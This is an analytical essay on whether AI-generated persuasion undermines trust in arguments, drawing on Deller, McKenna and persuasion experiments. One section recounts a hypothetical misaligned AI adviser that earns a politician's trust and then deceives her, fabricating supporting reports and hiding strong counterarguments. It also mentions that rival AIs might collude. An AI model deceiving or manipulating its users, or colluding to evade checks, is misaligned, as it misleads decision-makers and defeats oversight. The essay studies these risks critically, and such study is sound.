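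Deller's claim is about how common bad arguments will be. It differs from the familiar sceptical point that any argument might be wrong, which was just as true before AI existed. *Defeater Goes External*, a paper on the theory of knowledge, supports this distinction by holding that a mere suspicion of error does not undermine a belief, and that the grounds for doubt must be at least as strong as the grounds for the belief. By that standard, a forecast about future AI does not undermine what people have learned through argument so far. To doubt it, they would need good evidence that bad arguments had become common among those they actually meet.

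The calculation also assumes that the reader can judge an argument only by how convincing she finds it. Jewellers can distinguish moissanite from diamond by how each splits light, and a reader who doubts an economic argument can look up the figures. Philosophical arguments often can't be checked in a second way, so the conclusion is hardest to avoid in philosophy.

Deller adds that persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to believe what suits them. Someone who wants to believe she owes nothing to distant strangers could ask for an argument for that view and get a good one within seconds.

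### Whether persuasion will outrun truth

The first two steps are predictions, and the evidence for them is mixed. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España concluded from the research on political persuasion that persuasiveness and truthfulness "diverge". The newer GPT-4o in the British trials fits that conclusion, but the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because the false claims in those trials did not seem to be what persuaded people.

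Facts can persuade without being optimised when most of them favour one side. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI discussed conspiracy theories with people under several sets of instructions. When it only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points. Researchers could not detect a difference between this drop and the one produced by an AI told to persuade. Only the version that could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse.

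True claims may also have a limited advantage in conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when listeners had little confidence in their answers, AI was equally persuasive for true and false claims. When they were confident of the truth, arguments for a falsehood did relatively worse. This difference appeared in conversations but not when participants received only a hint, perhaps because discussion exposes contradictions. In the fourth experiment, the advantage of true claims was statistically significant for human persuaders but not for AI. The researchers suggest that the advantage may shrink as AI becomes more persuasive, and also that people may find it hard to argue for something they believe is false.

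This kind of advantage mostly protects people who already know the answer. Someone who has no settled view on a philosophical question gets little protection, and that is also when she most needs arguments.

For questions of opinion, it is unclear what a developer should measure. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that language models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand. Yet their arguments for positions they had not favoured received higher ratings for quality. A developer who rewarded persuasion would therefore favour different arguments from one who rewarded rated quality, and neither measure would show which position was right.

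Deller's second step is therefore difficult to test in ethics, where it matters most. Researchers can compare persuasiveness with accuracy in politics or science by checking the claims, but in ethics they would first have to know which conclusions are true.

### Refusing to be persuaded

According to McKenna, Deller argues that trying to protect people by making them harder to persuade leads to a dilemma. If vigilant people still find AI's arguments convincing, the problem remains. If they become resistant enough to reject those arguments, they will also reject sound ones and learn nothing from either. Someone in the eighteenth century who dismissed every unfamiliar moral argument would have dismissed the case against slavery.

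Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not make them more resistant. In one condition of the conspiracy experiment, researchers gave participants this warning, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably less than without it.

Wei Dai has imagined a system that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, including a moral one, for a given audience. Nobody could then join a discussion without risking their values. One reply is that many people may already live in such a world, since others can easily out-argue them. It may be sensible for them to give up on evaluating clever arguments (content vigilance) and ask whether the speaker is on their side (source vigilance).

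This can be a reasonable policy, and it shows how to avoid Deller's conclusion. The reader in the example could remain 80% confident in the original 100 arguments if she knew which ones they were. She could be more confident still in arguments from a source that was right 95% of the time. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025) finds no general reason to trust AI less than people, who also lie and make mistakes. It compares a chatbot with two friends who discuss the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya. A very well-informed and trustworthy friend is a better source than the chatbot, and an ill-informed, untrustworthy one is worse. Few friends are that well-informed and trustworthy on a wide range of subjects.

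Judging an AI as a source is harder than judging a friend. *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI* points out that there is no human speaker whose record people can inspect. Developers and users can partly make up for this by recording how often a system gets facts right. But nobody can keep such a record for moral advice without already knowing which advice was good.

Rival advisers can help even without a record, because each has a reason to mention what the others left out. McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." But two AIs that learned philosophy from the same books and the same raters may share a mistake, as model judges often do. When they agree, a reader can't be sure they are right, because both may have learned to say what philosophers like to hear.

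### Trust earned by being right

An AI's record of good advice can make people more vulnerable to its false claims. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical busy politician with an AI adviser. She once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells her that a long-serving human adviser is secretly undermining her. A think-tank report and many messages from constituents seem to support this, but AI helped to produce them. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the AI shows her the weakest counterarguments. The false claim only has to resemble the AI's many surprising claims that turned out to be true, so the AI doesn't need to convince her of anything absurd, such as that 1 + 1 = 3.

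The AI's honest answers give her good reason to trust it on routine questions, but no further reason to trust it on a crucial one. Suppose she starts out 99% sure that the AI is honest about everything and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will deceive her on one crucial matter. Either kind of AI would have answered her first 200 routine questions honestly, so those answers don't change the 1%. A 1% risk might be acceptable for one politician, but if thousands of officials rely on the same model, it could mislead all of them at once.

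One critic of the scenario replied that human experts already put politicians in this position. Experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, yet democracies have survived. The critic expected much worse outcomes only if decision-makers could no longer understand the issues at all, even with help from opposing advisers. The danger would then come from a temptation to defer to a very competent AI, not from its skill at persuasion.

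The scenario's author replied that an AI would also summarise documents and decide what officials see, and that human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once. The critic agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AI systems this capable. They still disagree mainly about how capable the systems will be and whether "persuasion" is the right word. Such deference fits the second sense of "unfathomable" used here, in which a judge accepts what she can't follow.

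A rival AI might expose the lie, but the scenario's author doubts this would be reliable. The two AIs might collude, or the rival might never see the relevant exchange. There may also be no lie to expose if the adviser has only emphasised some evidence and ignored the rest. The author deliberately assumes a worst case in which AI systems are trying to deceive people and there are no safeguards against it, so the scenario shows what could happen rather than what is likely.

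Some of the reasoning applies without those assumptions. An AI could be right about medicine, law and engineering for years and then recommend a mistaken moral principle that it had learned from its raters. People would have the same reasons to believe the AI as before, and they couldn't catch the mistake by looking for deception, because the AI wouldn't be deceiving them.

### Who supplies the arguments

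McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, because vigilance may limit how far anyone can be persuaded. In his 2025 paper, he worries more about who controls the supply of arguments. He makes his case harder to argue by setting aside liars and propagandists and supposing that companies use AI to offer real reasons for conclusions they believe.

People rarely think of all the arguments about an issue themselves, so they depend on what McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments", supplied by friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks. Ideally, this marketplace would offer a fair sample of the arguments on each side. McKenna compares persuasive AI to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and, in the popular image, would argue for any conclusion. AI can produce such arguments in minutes and in huge quantities, but only a few companies can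 afford to build the leading systems. Those companies could therefore determine the balance of arguments on an issue, even if they have good intentions.

Suppose there are 20 good arguments on each side of a moral question, and a company's AI tends to offer 15 from one side and five from the other. Each argument would survive careful checking, but a reader who fairly weighed the 20 they were shown would still get a distorted picture of the question.

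In his 2026 commentary, McKenna uses the same emphasis on quantity to revise Deller's argument. Mass production made moissanite a problem for jewellers, regardless of how easily each stone passed the test. Similarly, in the example of the 1,000 arguments, the 900 from AI were no more persuasive than the others. So the defeat argument needs only a very large number of bad arguments that are about as persuasive as human ones, and doesn't require AI to be superhumanly persuasive. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* also warns that large quantities of AI-written messages can be a problem even if each is only modestly persuasive.

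McKenna expects groups with different commitments to flood public debate with arguments for incompatible conclusions. If the arguments are spread evenly over five incompatible answers, at most a fifth of them can have a true conclusion. The same is true of ten philosophers who defend five theories, but McKenna doesn't think their arguments are worthless. He explains the difference by scarcity, since human arguments take time and effort to produce. Scarcity gives readers time to examine the arguments, though it doesn't change the proportion that are wrong. At two hours each, ten arguments take 20 hours to study, while 10,000 would take about ten years of full-time work.

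A flood of AI arguments might also do less damage if it came from both sides rather than one. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, raises the possibility that the opposing arguments would cancel out. People would then be hard to manipulate, but they would also learn little from argument.

McKenna's two papers describe different dangers. In the first, a few companies tilt the balance of arguments, and in the second, many groups produce more arguments than anyone can examine. Both could happen at once if many groups used models from the same few companies. But measures against one danger might worsen the other, since adding suppliers would weaken those companies' control but also increase the number of arguments.

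Deller proposes regulating persuasive AI and doing technical work to make it truthful. McKenna thinks these remedies are too small for a problem of overproduction, and he distrusts regulation as a cure for market domination, although governments do use competition law for that purpose. In the earlier paper he also expects any rules to be politically contested. For example, a health authority might use AI to encourage vaccination, and people who thought the vaccine did more harm than good would see this as an abuse. A rule that allowed AI to persuade people only of true conclusions would need someone to decide which conclusions are true. They could at least use trial results to judge claims about a vaccine, but to judge a moral principle they would have only the kind of arguments that the rule was meant to control.
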